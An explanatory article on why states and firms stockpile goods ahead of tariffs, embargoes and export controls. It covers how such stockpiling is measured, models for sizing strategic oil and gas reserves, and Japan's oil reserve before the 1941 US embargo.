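# Stockpiling in anticipation of trade sanctions

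## Why buyers stock up before a trade restriction, and how it is measured

Anticipatory stockpiling means buying more of a good than current use requires because a trade restriction seems likely. The buyer may be a state or a firm. The restriction may be a tariff (a tax on imports), an embargo, or an export control, under which a seller needs a government licence before it can ship. Japan stored oil in the years before the American embargo of 1941, and South Africa kept a crude oil reserve through the embargoes of the apartheid era. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei stocked up on chips before US rules cut off most of its supply in 2020. American importers have several times rushed to bring in goods before a tariff deadline.

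In writing on sanctions, the state that imposes a restriction is called the sender, and the state or firm it is aimed at is the target. The notice period runs from the first credible sign of a restriction to the day it takes effect. Pull-forward, or front-loading, is buying before that day what would otherwise have been bought after it. Payback is the later fall in purchases while buyers use up what they stored. Analysts usually give the size of a stock in months of cover, which is the stock divided by monthly use. A target with twelve months of cover has a year to find another supplier, so a sender that gives long notice may weaken its own restriction.

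### Stockpiling and other reasons to hold stock

Firms always hold some stock, mostly for routine reasons. Reference for Business' *Inventory Types*, an entry in a management encyclopaedia, sorts stock by its purpose. Cycle stock exists because firms order in batches, and transit stock is whatever is on a ship or a lorry. Safety stock protects against late deliveries, faulty batches and jumps in demand. Firms build anticipation stock ahead of a particular event, such as a price increase, a strike or the Christmas season. Goods bought ahead of a trade restriction belong in this last category.

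A firm tops up its safety stock indefinitely, but it builds an anticipatory stock towards a deadline and then runs it down. The industrial engineers' standard glossary, IISE's *Z94.14*, makes the same distinction for what production planners call a hedge, which resembles safety stock but has "the dimension of timing as well as amount". The distinction can blur, since a firm that has had one bad scare may decide to keep three months of stock permanently instead of one.

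Speculation differs in what the buyer plans to do with the goods. In *Speculation and Economic Stability* (1976), the economist Nicholas Kaldor defines it as buying goods to resell later because one expects the price to change. The definition excludes gains from using the goods, transforming them or moving them between markets. A phone maker that stores chips for its own assembly line is not speculating, but a trader who buys the same chips to sell after a ban is. Both add to imports before the deadline, and customs figures do not separate them.

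### A tariff raises the price, a ban removes the supply

After a tariff, buyers can still get the good by paying more, so each stored unit saves them either the tariff or the extra cost of the next-best source, whichever is smaller. Cook, Dzholos and Matschke (2025), in *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?*, studied two groups of Chinese goods on which the United States announced higher tariffs in May 2024. Imports of electric-vehicle batteries surged before the tariff took effect, but imports of steel and aluminium did not. More than half of US battery imports came from China, and batteries cost at least 20% more to make elsewhere, whereas American buyers could get steel and aluminium at home or from Canada.

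After a ban, the buyer has only the units already in stock. The loss from each missing unit then depends little on the unit's price. If a missing $100 component holds up a machine that sells for thousands, the buyer loses the profit on the machine. Substitutes and smuggling limit the loss, but it can still be much larger than any likely tariff. The loss under export licensing falls between those from a tariff and a ban, since the buyer may still get some units, though late and unpredictably.

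### How much stock is worth holding

The basic calculation needs three numbers: the chance *p* that the restriction comes, the loss *L* that one stored unit would avoid, and the cost *h* of holding a unit for a month. A unit that the buyer gets just before the deadline and uses *m* months later costs *h* × *m* to hold. Holding it pays as long as

*p* × *L* > *h* × *m*

and the longest cover worth having is therefore *pL*/*h* months. The buyer pays the holding cost whether or not the restriction arrives, because by then the goods are already in the warehouse; only the saving depends on *p*. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, give the version for a certain price change: buying ahead makes sense if holding costs less than the price difference.

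A buyer might see a 50% chance of a restriction on a good that costs 100 to buy and 2 a month to hold. If the restriction would be a tariff of 25, the expected saving from stocking up is 12.5 a unit, enough to justify about 6 months' supply. If it would be a ban that costs the buyer 200 for each missing unit, the expected saving is 100 a unit, enough for 50 months' supply. If the good ages quickly and costs 5 a month to hold, the ban justifies only 20 months' supply.

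| Holding cost per month | Cover against a tariff of 25 | Cover against a ban costing 200 per missing unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 months | 100 months |
| 2 | 6.25 months | 50 months |
| 4 | about 3 months | 25 months |
| 5 | 2.5 months | 20 months |

A holding cost of 2 a month on a good costing 100 is close to the usual figure. In *A System Dynamics Model to Determine the Value of Inventory Holding Cost*, Odedairo, Alaba and Edem (2020) collect published estimates that run from 12% to 50% of the purchase price a year, with 25% a common choice. The cost covers interest on the money tied up, warehouse space, insurance, taxes, damage, theft and obsolescence. For the same good, the published range is 1 to a little over 4 a month. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range cuts the stock worth buying before the tariff from a year's supply to three months' supply. They add that many managers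 still set the figure by benchmark or intuition, so two sensible firms facing the same tariff may buy very different amounts.

Each additional unit in the stock also brings a smaller expected gain. For a buyer who uses one unit a month, the unit for the first month after the deadline has an expected gain of 10.5, the second 8.5, and the sixth only 0.5. The first three units account for 25.5 of the total expected gain of 33, so a buyer who is short of money gives up fairly little by buying only three months' supply.

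The example leaves out several limits on stockpiling, including money. A buyer who normally spends 100 a month would have to pay 5,000 at once for fifty months of cover. The holding cost includes interest, but a firm may be unable to borrow the sum at any rate, or may have to cut something else to find it. Apricitas' *Tariffs are Already Stalling the Economy* gives the case of a builder who slows construction to afford timber ahead of a tariff. Sellers have limits too. The surge in Chinese batteries peaked two months after the announcement, which Cook and colleagues attribute to the time needed to make and ship the extra orders. No factory can produce four years' supply in a short notice period. Storage costs also jump once the warehouse is full, because the next unit needs a new warehouse.

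A buyer may also no longer want in month 50 what it wants today, especially in electronics. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) models shops that draw on a supply nobody will replenish and sell a product that will go out of fashion at an unknown date. In equilibrium, once a run on the supply starts, a shop adds units until the chance that a customer will ever want the last one drops to *η*/(*η* + *μ*), where *η* is the cost of a leftover unit and *μ* the cost of a missing one. If a missing unit costs 200 and a leftover that has become worthless costs 100, the shop stops when that chance reaches one in three. Formal models of national reserves also let the embargo's date and length vary.

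### Three ways to measure it

Buyers who fear sanctions seldom publish their stocks, so outsiders have to infer them, and they mostly use imports, inventories or orders.

Import data are the easiest to get. Cook and colleagues took price-adjusted growth in imports from China and subtracted the part predicted by growth in total US imports of the same category. The remainder, "excess import growth", passed 15 percentage points for batteries in July 2024. This measure is much more reliable than total imports, which a few products can dominate. US goods imports rose by a record $36.2 billion in January 2025, but S&P Global's *Gold rush* (2025) traced $20.5 billion of the rise to the category that includes gold bars, most of which went by air to vaults in New York. Imports of one class of hormone ingredients rose by another $7.9 billion, nearly all of it from Ireland to Indiana. Apart from these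 and computers, the analysis found little sign of front-loading to beat tariffs.

Owners moved gold into the United States because they expected that a tariff might raise the value of gold already there, according to Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*. These imports did not increase the number of days any manufacturer could operate from its stock. The inflow also distorted the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of economic growth, which fell from 2.3% to −1.5% in a week, partly because the model counted the bars as goods for consumption.

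Import values are also an imperfect measure because they mix price with quantity. *Tariff Front-Running* (Carreras-Valle and Lee, 2026), which followed 5,776 US firms from 2012 to 2019, used dollar values because tonnes of steel can't sensibly be added to pairs of shoes. The paper supports this choice with evidence that import prices before tax held steady through the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Before a ban, when buyers compete for the same goods, prices may well rise, and dollar values would then overstate the stockpile. Firms also import irregularly. The median firm in the study imported in only 20 of 32 quarters, so one large shipment may just be the usual order.

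Some import surges only move existing stock from one country to another. *Racing Against Tariffs* (de Soyres, Goernemann and Machol, 2025) compared economies in the first quarter of 2025 and found that each extra percentage point of growth from net exports typically came with 0.4 points less growth from inventories. Exporters were partly supplying American buyers from stock they already held.

Inventories are a more direct measure of stockpiling. The Canadian bank RBC puts the rise in US inventories in the first quarter of 2025 at $172 billion after inflation, followed by three quarterly drawdowns, so a single series shows both the early buying and the later decline. But stocks also grow for other reasons. The Bank of England's *How is stockbuilding affecting UK growth?* counts finished goods and work in progress as well as raw materials, and finished goods pile up when customers stop buying.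 *The Cost of Delivery Delays* (2025) reports that American manufacturers held input stocks worth about 26 days of sales in 2018 and about 29 in 2024, but slower deliveries alone would give a firm reason to hold more. The ratio of stocks to sales can also fall while buyers are stockpiling. Of three US sectors that the data company CEIC compared in early 2025, computers and electronics had the most front-loading and the steepest decline in that ratio.

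Official inventory figures also arrive late. Early in 2019, with Britain about to leave the European Union, a survey of manufacturers recorded unprecedented stockpiling of inputs, but the UK's fiscal forecaster, the OBR, noted that official data for the end of 2018 showed only limited evidence of it. Two years later, the national statistics office, the ONS (2021), found it hard to separate stockpiling for Brexit from stockpiling for the pandemic, because the government had asked healthcare businesses to hold six weeks of supplies to prepare for Brexit while coronavirus cases were rising fast.

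The gap between orders and deliveries is an unreliable measure of how much buyers tried and failed to stockpile, because buyers who expect a shortage may order more than they want. If a seller short of goods fills half of every order, a buyer who wants 100 units orders 200. Lee and colleagues describe computer firms in the 1980s that feared a shortage of memory chips, placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Hewlett-Packard once rationed a popular printer, expanded capacity based on the orders, and lost millions of dollars when resellers cancelled.

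Some surges in orders, though, reflect real rather than phantom demand. Bray and colleagues studied a Chinese supermarket chain whose distribution centre filled orders in the sequence they arrived, so stores gained nothing by exaggerating. When the centre's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, stores still ordered 31% more often, and they meant to keep the goods. The centre filled only 36% of orders at those times, against 95% otherwise, so delivery records alone would have hidden much of the hoarding. Interpreting a rise in orders therefore requires knowing how the seller shares out scarce stock and how many orders disappear when the shortage ends.

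### Why a baseline comes first

Stockpiling is only the part of purchases that exceeds what buyers would have bought anyway. US imports of computers and related equipment, for example, were already 57% higher in December 2024 than a year earlier, as investment in AI grew fast. If year-over-year growth had reached 70% in the month before a deadline, imports would have exceeded the existing trend by only about 8% (170 divided by 157).

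A later drop in imports, known as payback, helps to distinguish stockpiling from growing demand. In March 2025, US imports of euro area chemicals and Taiwanese IT products both jumped well above trend, as de Soyres and colleagues show. Chemical imports fell back in April and largely reversed the jump, as expected when buyers pull purchases forward. Imports of the Taiwanese goods kept rising, which points to growing demand but does not rule out stockpiling, because strong growth can hide the payback. US imports rose under the 2025 tariffs, but Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* that they would have fallen by 10% without the AI-driven investment boom.

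To build a baseline, Carreras-Valle and Lee compare each month with the same month of 2016, which removes seasonal swings, and compare goods subject to a tariff with goods that were not. They also find that firms facing a tariff on one country's product bought more of that product from other countries before the tariff took effect. An analyst who uses imports from those other countries as the baseline therefore subtracts part of the stockpile. Cook and colleagues' comparison with total imports can have the same problem.

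The estimate also depends on when stockpiling is assumed to start. In the firm data, imports and inventories began to rise four quarters before the tariff, roughly when the government opened its investigations. A trend fitted to the final year before a deadline therefore already includes a good deal of stockpiling, which makes the measured excess too small. A fall in purchases after the deadline is also hard to interpret, because a tariff reduces purchases permanently while buyers are also using up their stocks. Threats that lapse are more informative because the higher tariff never takes effect and so cannot explain the fall. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, its normal tariff treatment in the United States had to be renewed every year. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that trade rose before the decision and fell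 after renewal, although importers seem to have put the yearly chance of losing that treatment at only about 3%.

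## How large a reserve should be when an embargo is possible

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and several of its allies, and stockpiling oil became government policy. Congress authorised the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a state-owned store of crude, in 1975. Members of the new International Energy Agency agreed to hold oil equal to 90 days of net imports. The number of days covered rises when net imports fall, even if the reserve stays the same size. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy puts the US reserve at 440 days of net imports in July 2019, and recommends treating it as insurance instead of looking for its optimal size, as economists had done since the 1970s.

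### When to fill a reserve and when to release it

The simplest case is a small country whose purchases do not move the world price, as in *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985). For such a country, storing a barrel of oil is worthwhile only if the expected rise in its price at least covers the cost of holding it. Suppose oil costs 100 a barrel, and keeping a barrel for a year costs 20, of which 5 is interest and 15 storage. If the chance of an embargo is 10% a year, a stored barrel pays for itself only if its price would jump by at least 200 when the embargo began, because 10% of 200 is 20.

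The first barrels pass this test easily, since they would go to the most urgent uses. Each further barrel lowers the price at which oil would sell on the first day of an embargo, and the country should stop buying when that price would be 300. In general, the target reserve *S\** satisfies

*p*(*S\**) = *p*₀ + (*r* *p*₀ + *c*)/*λ*

where *p*(*S\**) is the first-day price, *p*₀ the world price, *r* the interest rate, *c* the yearly storage cost and *λ* the yearly chance of an embargo. If the chance doubles to 20%, the first-day price should be only 200, which takes a larger reserve. Since buying does not raise the world price, the country has no reason to spread its purchases out and should fill the reserve at once.

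During the embargo the price should rise gradually. A barrel kept for another year must gain enough value to cover that year's interest and storage, which come to 30 at a price of 300. The country therefore uses a little less oil each month and sells the last barrel when the price reaches the level it would have had with no reserve. If the embargo may end on any day, whoever holds oil also risks a drop in its price back to 100. If the chance of the embargo ending is 50% a year, this adds an expected loss of 100 a year, so the price has to start rising by 130 a year instead of 30. The country therefore releases its oil much faster and needs a smaller reserve.

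Behrens (1990), in *Optimal stockpiling policies for resource-dependent economies*, uses a similar model in which the imported resource is an input to production, and finds that the best policy also depends crucially on the country's access to capital markets.

### When storing moves the price

*Storage and Security of Supply in the Medium Run* (Chaton, Creti and Villeneuve, 2008) drops the assumption of a fixed world price. In its model, competing firms store natural gas because a permanent supply crisis may come, and their buying raises the price of gas for everyone before any crisis. The firms fill their stores quickly at first, then more and more slowly as the expected gain shrinks, and never quite reach the target.

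One calculation, based on rough figures for the British gas market in 2006, assumes a normal price of £0.60 a therm, a crisis price of £12 with empty stores, and a 2% yearly chance of crisis. The target reserve is then 7.7 billion therms, or about two and a half months of normal consumption. Even with full stores, the price would jump to about £9 on the first day of a crisis. The stored gas would last for up to 5.4 years, because the crisis cuts off only part of the supply and high prices reduce demand. Dividing a stock by normal consumption can therefore greatly understate how long it will last.

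The target depends heavily on the chance of a crisis. With their other figures unchanged, the formula gives the following.

| Yearly chance of crisis | Target stock (billion therms) | Months of normal consumption | First-day price with full stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | £12.00 |
| 2% | 7.7 | 2.6 | £9.15 |
| 3% | 36 | 12 | £6.30 |
| 4% | 61 | 20 | £4.88 |

A reserve is not worth holding if the risk of an embargo is below 1.5% a year. Above that, the target size is very sensitive to the estimated risk. It is almost five times larger at 3% than at 2%, a difference in risk that no ministry can detect. Most countries would run out of physical capacity well before they had stored twenty months of supply.

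If firms expect a crisis to last longer than 5.4 years, which is how long full stores would last, they store as much as they would for a permanent one. They store less if they expect a shorter crisis.

If firms learn the date of an embargo far enough ahead, they store nothing at first, because gas costs money to keep. They start some time before the date and buy faster as it approaches. If the warning is short, the price jumps on the day of the announcement, and some firms will already have kept a stock as a precaution. Accelerating purchases therefore suggest that firms are preparing for a known deadline, and slowing ones that they are acting on a general fear.

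### Buying from a cartel

These models treat the embargo as a chance event. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, instead model the seller as a cartel that considers the buyer's stock when setting its price. In the first of two periods, the cartel sets a price and the buying country's government decides how much to store. In the second, the cartel sets a new price and the government releases its stock.

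The stock lowers the second price because it takes away some of the cartel's customers. Suppose consumers buy 100 units minus the price, production and storage are free, and nobody discounts the future. Solving the model backwards from the last decision gives these results:

| | Without a stock | With a stock |
|---|---|---|
| Units stored | 0 | 29.4 |
| Price in period 1 | 50 | 52.9 |
| Price in period 2 | 50 | 35.3 |
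| Cartel's revenue | 5,000 | 5,294 |
| Buying country's net benefit | 2,500 | 2,682 |

The government loses about 519 on the stock, since it buys at 52.9 and sells at 35.3. Consumers gain more than that from lower prices in the second period. The cartel gains too, because it sells 76 units in the first period instead of 50. In the paper's models, the producer always benefits from the buyer's ability to store, while the buyer usually benefits but sometimes loses.

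The result may not apply to oil, because Nichols and Zeckhauser derive it for goods that the cartel can produce indefinitely. They call the net benefits of stockpiling limited resources "problematical".

### Making the good at home, or doing without it

A country can also prepare by learning to make the good itself. In *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, Arad and Hillman consider a country that can import safely now but may face an embargo later. Making the good at home costs more than importing it, but producing some now lowers the cost of producing it later. Their example is Israel, which already built the Kfir fighter-bomber and had to decide whether to build its successor or rely on buying aircraft abroad.

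The country should produce at a loss until the loss on one more unit equals the chance of an embargo times the amount that the experience of making that unit would save during one. If imports cost 100 per unit and home production costs 130, each unit made at home loses 30 today. If making one more unit now would lower the later cost of each of the 200 units needed in an embargo by 0.5, it would save 100 in total, and making it is worthwhile once the chance of an embargo exceeds 30%. This example leaves out risk aversion, which the paper includes. The country should produce more at home when an embargo is more likely. The later price of imports if trade continues doesn't affect how much it should produce now, because it would then go back to importing and never use what it had learned.

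Private firms will not produce at a loss now without help, because the whole industry shares the knowledge they gain and they can at best break even later. Arad and Hillman therefore recommend a production subsidy, which they prefer to a tariff.

Inventing a substitute, as South Africa did with synthetic fuel, is a more ambitious version of the same idea. In *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, Bahel (2011) models an oil importer that can hold reserves and research a substitute at the same time, without knowing when embargoes will come or how long they will last. The country aims for a reserve that declines over time, and its incentive to develop a substitute grows as the reserve runs down. This makes sense because a substitute is worth most to a country with little in reserve. A large stock therefore gives a target country time to find an alternative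 but makes the search less urgent.

In *Uncertainty, Risk Aversion, and Optimal Defense Against Interruptions in Supply*, McGuire compares reserves, home production and stand-by capacity, and shows that the best mix depends on how risk-averse the country is.

### Whether private firms store enough

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, the government buys at high prices and sells at low ones, which no private trader would do. The case for private storage is stronger when nobody can influence the embargo. In the model of Chaton and colleagues, competing profit-maximizing firms build exactly the stock that is best for society, because they earn the most by selling gas when it is scarcest.

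Dresch (1984), in *U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy*, applies this reasoning to minerals needed in wartime. Traders weigh a large profit if war comes against small yearly losses if it doesn't, and Dresch sees no reason why a government office would judge the odds better. Public stocks also displace private ones, because traders who expect the government to sell in a crisis expect lower prices and so hold less. A public stock adds fully to the national total only once it is so large that traders no longer store for that crisis. Dresch argues that a stock of that size also hides part of the cost of a conflict and encourages a more provocative foreign policy.

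The argument for relying on private storage is weakest on whether traders can expect to keep their profits. Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, hold that public storage is justified only if something distorts the private market, but they treat any future price ceiling that the government cannot rule out as a distortion. In the British gas example, private firms would store nothing if they expected a cap below about £9. Dresch asks for firm guarantees against price controls and confiscation, then doubts that investors would believe them. That doubt seriously weakens the argument, since an embargo severe enough to justify a large reserve is also likely to bring demands for price controls.

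Governments may run a reserve badly, though. Chaton and colleagues calculate that a government that must cap prices, but otherwise manages its stores as well as possible, would secure 86% of the possible benefit when starting from empty stores. If it instead filled the stores twice as fast and released them half as fast, the country would be better off with no storage. According to Murphy and Oliveira, releases in the United States are slow because politicians tend to hoard the reserve during crises and bureaucratic procedure delays sales.

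Private holders can also offset a public release by adding the oil to their own stocks. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* reports that analysts blamed much of the price rise in two of three oil shocks on firms that built up their stocks in the hope of profit.

Some governments try to avoid the expense by requiring companies to hold extra stock. Vincent finds that such mandates cost governments little but do little for energy security. Governments can also lend oil and require borrowers to return more than they took, which enlarges the reserve. The United States lent 172 million barrels from its reserve and expects about 200 million back by 2028, roughly 16% more, according to *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026).

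Oil still in the ground is also a reserve. *Pricing and depletion of an exhaustible resource* (Hillman and Long, 1983) shows that competing domestic producers who foresee a cut in imports leave the right amount in the ground. Producers who expect to dominate the home market after the cut extract too much beforehand. The argument for private storage therefore depends on competition as well as secure profits. A manufacturer that stores parts for its own factory depends less on either, because it avoids its own losses and doesn't need to resell at a crisis price. But it has no reason to count the benefit to other firms, which can be large if stocks affect whether the embargo happens.

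### Stocks as a deterrent

An embargo costs the sender its sales, so a sender that expects the target to hold out may not impose one. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that a stock that makes an embargo less likely is a public good, because it makes every buyer in the country safer, whoever paid for the oil. Competing private firms will therefore store too little, even if they expect no price controls.

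Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, models the threat as a repeated game between the United States and OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. In normal times, OPEC does not restrict output, and the United States adds to its reserve only as fast as its oil consumption grows. If OPEC cuts output, the United States releases oil to lower the price and make the cut unprofitable, after which both sides can return to normal. OPEC knows that the releases must stop when the reserve is empty, so the reserve must be large enough that OPEC would not gain by waiting for it to run out. Ahn calculates that a reserve of feasible size would be enough. The American reserve then held roughly 700 million barrels, and President Bush intended to raise its capacity above a billion.

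Ahn's model begins with a reserve already in place, so it does not cover the build-up. A sender that expects to impose an embargo at some point has a reason to do so early, while the target is still filling its tanks. A reserve is therefore least reliable as a deterrent while it is being built.

Reserves may matter even if no embargo follows. *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources* (Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi, 1984) studies reserve policy when a country's ability to withstand an embargo affects the terms on which it trades.

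Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, argues that embargoes work best for a sender known for not using them, because targets that expect an embargo reduce their exposure. Soviet trade figures for the 1970s seem to show a deliberate attempt to rely less on Western technology, but no similar attempt for grain. One explanation Smith offers is that Soviet planners feared American pressure more over technology. In Smith's view, the United States had the worst combination, a reputation for imposing embargoes often and unsuccessfully.

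Smith also notes that embargoes weaken with time, as the target finds other suppliers and methods. A stock that covers only the early months may therefore prevent much of the damage, and one that lasts until a substitute arrives can make the embargo nearly pointless.

### When the seller rations its customers

In all of these models, the buyer can purchase as much as it wants at the going price. Before a restriction, many buyers may want extra stock at once, and the seller may have to divide a limited supply among them. Buyers then usually inflate their orders, as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described in 1997.

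Suppose two buyers each want 100 units and the seller has 120, which it divides in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 60. If one of them orders 200, it gets 80 and the other only 40. The other buyer responds by ordering 200 as well, and both are back at 60. The seller now has orders for 400 units, although the buyers want only 200 in total.

Buyers stop exaggerating their orders only if ordering too much carries a risk. Suppose the seller is equally likely to have only 120 units or enough to fill every order. A missing unit costs a buyer 10, and an unwanted unit costs 2. Each buyer then orders 150, because at that point ordering one more unit would bring an extra 0.2 of a unit, worth 2, if supply is short, and would cost 2 if supply is ample. If an unwanted unit costs only 1, each buyer orders 300. If buyers can cancel for free, nothing limits their orders.

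When supply is short in the example, inflated orders add nothing to anyone's stock. Allocating supply by past purchases removes the incentive to inflate orders, though it penalises buyers whose needs have grown.

### Goods that quickly become obsolete

A barrel of oil will be as useful in ten years as it is today, but electronics and weapons become obsolete. Arad and Hillman give this as a reason for leaving storage out of their model of defence equipment.

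Loss of value acts like a higher interest rate. Ignoring storage costs, Chaton and colleagues calculate that with 5% interest and a 5% yearly chance of crisis, storage pays only if the crisis price is more than twice the normal price. If the good also loses 30% of its value each year, the crisis price must be more than eight times the normal price, so a standing reserve is rarely worth having. But if the chance of a ban rises to 50% a year, a crisis price 1.7 times the normal price is enough. Buyers of goods that lose value quickly should therefore hold little in quiet times and buy heavily when a ban looks close. This makes them much more dependent on warning than oil importers are.

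The rule for releasing stock changes too. Oil is worth saving for the later stages of an embargo, when it will be scarcer. A component that loses 30% of its value a year is worth saving only if scarcity raises its price enough to more than offset that loss, so the owner should usually use it early. The reserve models also treat all units as interchangeable, but after three years a buyer may need a newer generation of the good that did not exist when it was stockpiling.

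Deterrence also becomes more expensive, because a stock that loses 30% of its value a year needs that much replaced annually just to stay level, whereas Ahn's reserve needs only enough new oil each year to match growth in consumption. Learning to produce at home avoids that expense, since skills often carry over from one generation of a product to the next. But if foreign producers improve faster than the home industry learns, the cost gap widens, and Arad and Hillman's calculation must be redone for each new generation.

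## Japan's oil stocks before the embargo of 1941

Japan built up an oil reserve during the 1930s and began to rely on it in August 1941, when the United States stopped selling oil to Japan. Four months later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Many accounts say that Japan's leaders could see roughly when the reserve would run out and decided to fight while they still had enough oil. The strength of this explanation depends partly on how much oil Japan held and how fast it was using it, and estimates of both differ widely.

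### Building the reserve

Japan produced almost no oil. In 1931 imports made up about two-thirds of the petroleum products on its market, and local refineries made another fifth from imported crude (Yagashiro 2023, *The Worldwide Expansion of Japanese Trading Companies and US Enterprises*). The United States supplied 64% of Japan's oil imports by value in 1935–36. By 1940 its share was 77%, and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) supplied another 15% (Okazaki and Okubo 2024, *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*). Together, those two suppliers could cut off more than nine-tenths of Japan's oil imports.

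Some Japanese army officers had been thinking about how to withstand a trade cutoff since the 1920s. Kanji Ishihara, who studied Germany's defeat in the First World War, concluded that a country had to be able to endure a blockade to win a long war. In 1931 he helped start the conquest of Manchuria, partly to secure raw materials, but the territory did not solve Japan's oil problem.

In March 1934 the Japanese government passed a petroleum law that made foreign oil companies pay for part of a reserve. They had to build new tanks and keep six months' supply on top of their normal needs, Time magazine reported that year. The law also let the government set prices and import quotas. Officials meant to give all growth in the market to Japanese suppliers, according to the Waikato Times' *Japan's Oil Monopoly* (1934), so foreign firms would have little chance of recovering the cost of the tanks.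 Britain, the United States and the Netherlands complained in Tokyo. British Official Wireless's *Oil Monopoly in Orient* described the aim as "vast reserves of oil" at the companies' expense.

The government also tried to make oil from coal. A seven-year plan from 1937 called for 87 synthetic fuel plants, which were to produce about 14 million barrels a year by 1943. *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky 1994), a US Air Force thesis on the wartime attack on Japanese oil, describes the plan. Actual output in 1943 was about 2 million barrels, including other substitutes, according to *Oil & War*, a history of fuel in the Second World War. Its daily averages for Japan give the following yearly totals, in millions of barrels.

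| Year | Crude imports | Refined imports | Home output, including synthetics | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 18.4 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 35.2 |
| 1939 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 33.7 |
| 1940 | 22.1 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 40.8 |
| 1941 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 12.2 |

### Buying under tightening controls

Japan's oil reserve seems to have helped deter sanctions in 1937, after Japan began a full-scale war in China. A British government study that year found that even with American help, sanctions would take one or two years to work, because Japan had large oil reserves and the fighting in China used little oil. Britain had other reasons to hold back, above all the danger in Europe. In December President Roosevelt considered an oil embargo after Japanese forces sank an American gunboat, but decided it might provoke an armed response.

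Okazaki and Okubo trace how American controls then tightened in stages. In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, which left Washington free to restrict trade from January 1940. In July 1940 it began to require licences for exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. It banned scrap exports that autumn. By early 1941 the controls also covered copper, zinc and nickel, but Japan could still buy crude and ordinary fuel oil.

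Japan had about two years' warning that an oil embargo was possible. It imported 6.6 million barrels more in 1940 than in 1939, a rise of about a fifth, equal to roughly two months' supply. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling ahead of an embargo. But Wolborsky finds that the war in China was consuming much more oil than the government had planned, so much of the increase may have gone to current use. After Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, Japan also pressed the Dutch East Indies for more oil. The colonial authorities agreed to sell somewhat more, but far less than Japan demanded.

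Imports fell sharply even before the embargo. Japan imported 3.1 million barrels a month in 1940. If the 1941 figures are for the calendar year, it imported about 1.2 million a month from January to July. If they are for the Japanese fiscal year, which starts in April, it imported about 2.1 million a month before the embargo. Either way, Japan was probably already drawing on its reserve by the summer of 1941, whereas a buyer who knew the deadline would be expected to increase imports just before it.

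### How many months the oil would last

Wolborsky puts the reserve at 43 million barrels when Japan began to draw it down. According to Warships Research's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), the American naval attaché in Tokyo collected estimates that June ranging from 6 million to 10.8 million tons, or about 44 million to 79 million barrels. The low figure came from a Dutch source who admitted it might be an underestimate, and the high one came from the British. The attaché thought the British figure was closer to the truth. If Wolborsky's total is right, the British figure was more than 80% too high.

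Consumption is also uncertain. The attaché's Dutch source put it at about 5 million tons of crude and 940,000 tons of gasoline a year. The total is about 37 million barrels if the gasoline was refined from that crude, which is close to Japan's average supply from 1938 to 1940, or about 45 million if the gasoline was additional. The table below uses total supply as a rough measure of consumption and subtracts home output, which would continue under an embargo. All quantities are in millions of barrels.

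| Stock on 1 August 1941 | Monthly drain on the stock | Months of cover | Stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.1 (1940 supply less home output) | 14 | October 1942 |
| 43 | 2.7 (1938–40 average less home output) | 16 | November 1942 |
| 43 | 1.8 (needed to last two years) | 24 | August 1943 |
| 79 | 3.1 | 26 | Autumn 1943 |

Japanese leaders expected the stock to run out within two years. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a blog history of the period, gives eighteen to twenty-four months, or less if military operations expanded. To make 43 million barrels last two years, Japan would have had to drain them about two-fifths more slowly than in 1940. That may have been possible with severe civilian rationing, but it would have left little oil for a larger war.

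These averages also don't show who held the oil. According to Wolborsky, the navy owned 88% of the refined stocks and used about a million barrels a month. The attaché estimated naval storage capacity at 3.33 million tons or more, roughly 24 million barrels. If those tanks were full, the navy had about two years' supply at that rate, and the other 19 million barrels would have lasted the army and the civilian economy about nine months. The two sources are of uneven quality, but together they suggest that a national average is a poor guide to when particular users would run short.

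### From asset freeze to oil embargo

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which gave Japan bases for an advance towards the Dutch oilfields. Roosevelt responded on 25 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. The freeze was not formally an oil embargo, and according to the blog Giddy Minds (2022), Roosevelt and his cabinet expected to go on selling Japan some oil, after a delay and case by case.

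Japan, however, now needed American permission both to export oil from the United States and to pay for it. A committee of officials from three agencies controlled the licences, and Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated it. Acheson wanted to stop the oil completely and did not think this would provoke a war. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* describes how, in August, Roosevelt was at a conference at sea off Newfoundland and Secretary of State Cordell Hull was on holiday. The committee approved no oil, and Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too.

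Historians disagree about who was responsible for the de facto embargo. An Jae-ik's Korean-language study *From the 1941 Freeze of Japanese Assets to a De Facto Embargo* (2024) sets out the two standard accounts. Irvine Anderson blames a bureaucratic tangle that kept officials from carrying out their leaders' intentions. Jonathan Utley holds that Acheson imposed the embargo without authority. Both think Roosevelt meant some oil to keep reaching Japan. Okazaki and Okubo describe the embargo more simply as an effective ban that Washington imposed on 1 August through strict licensing.

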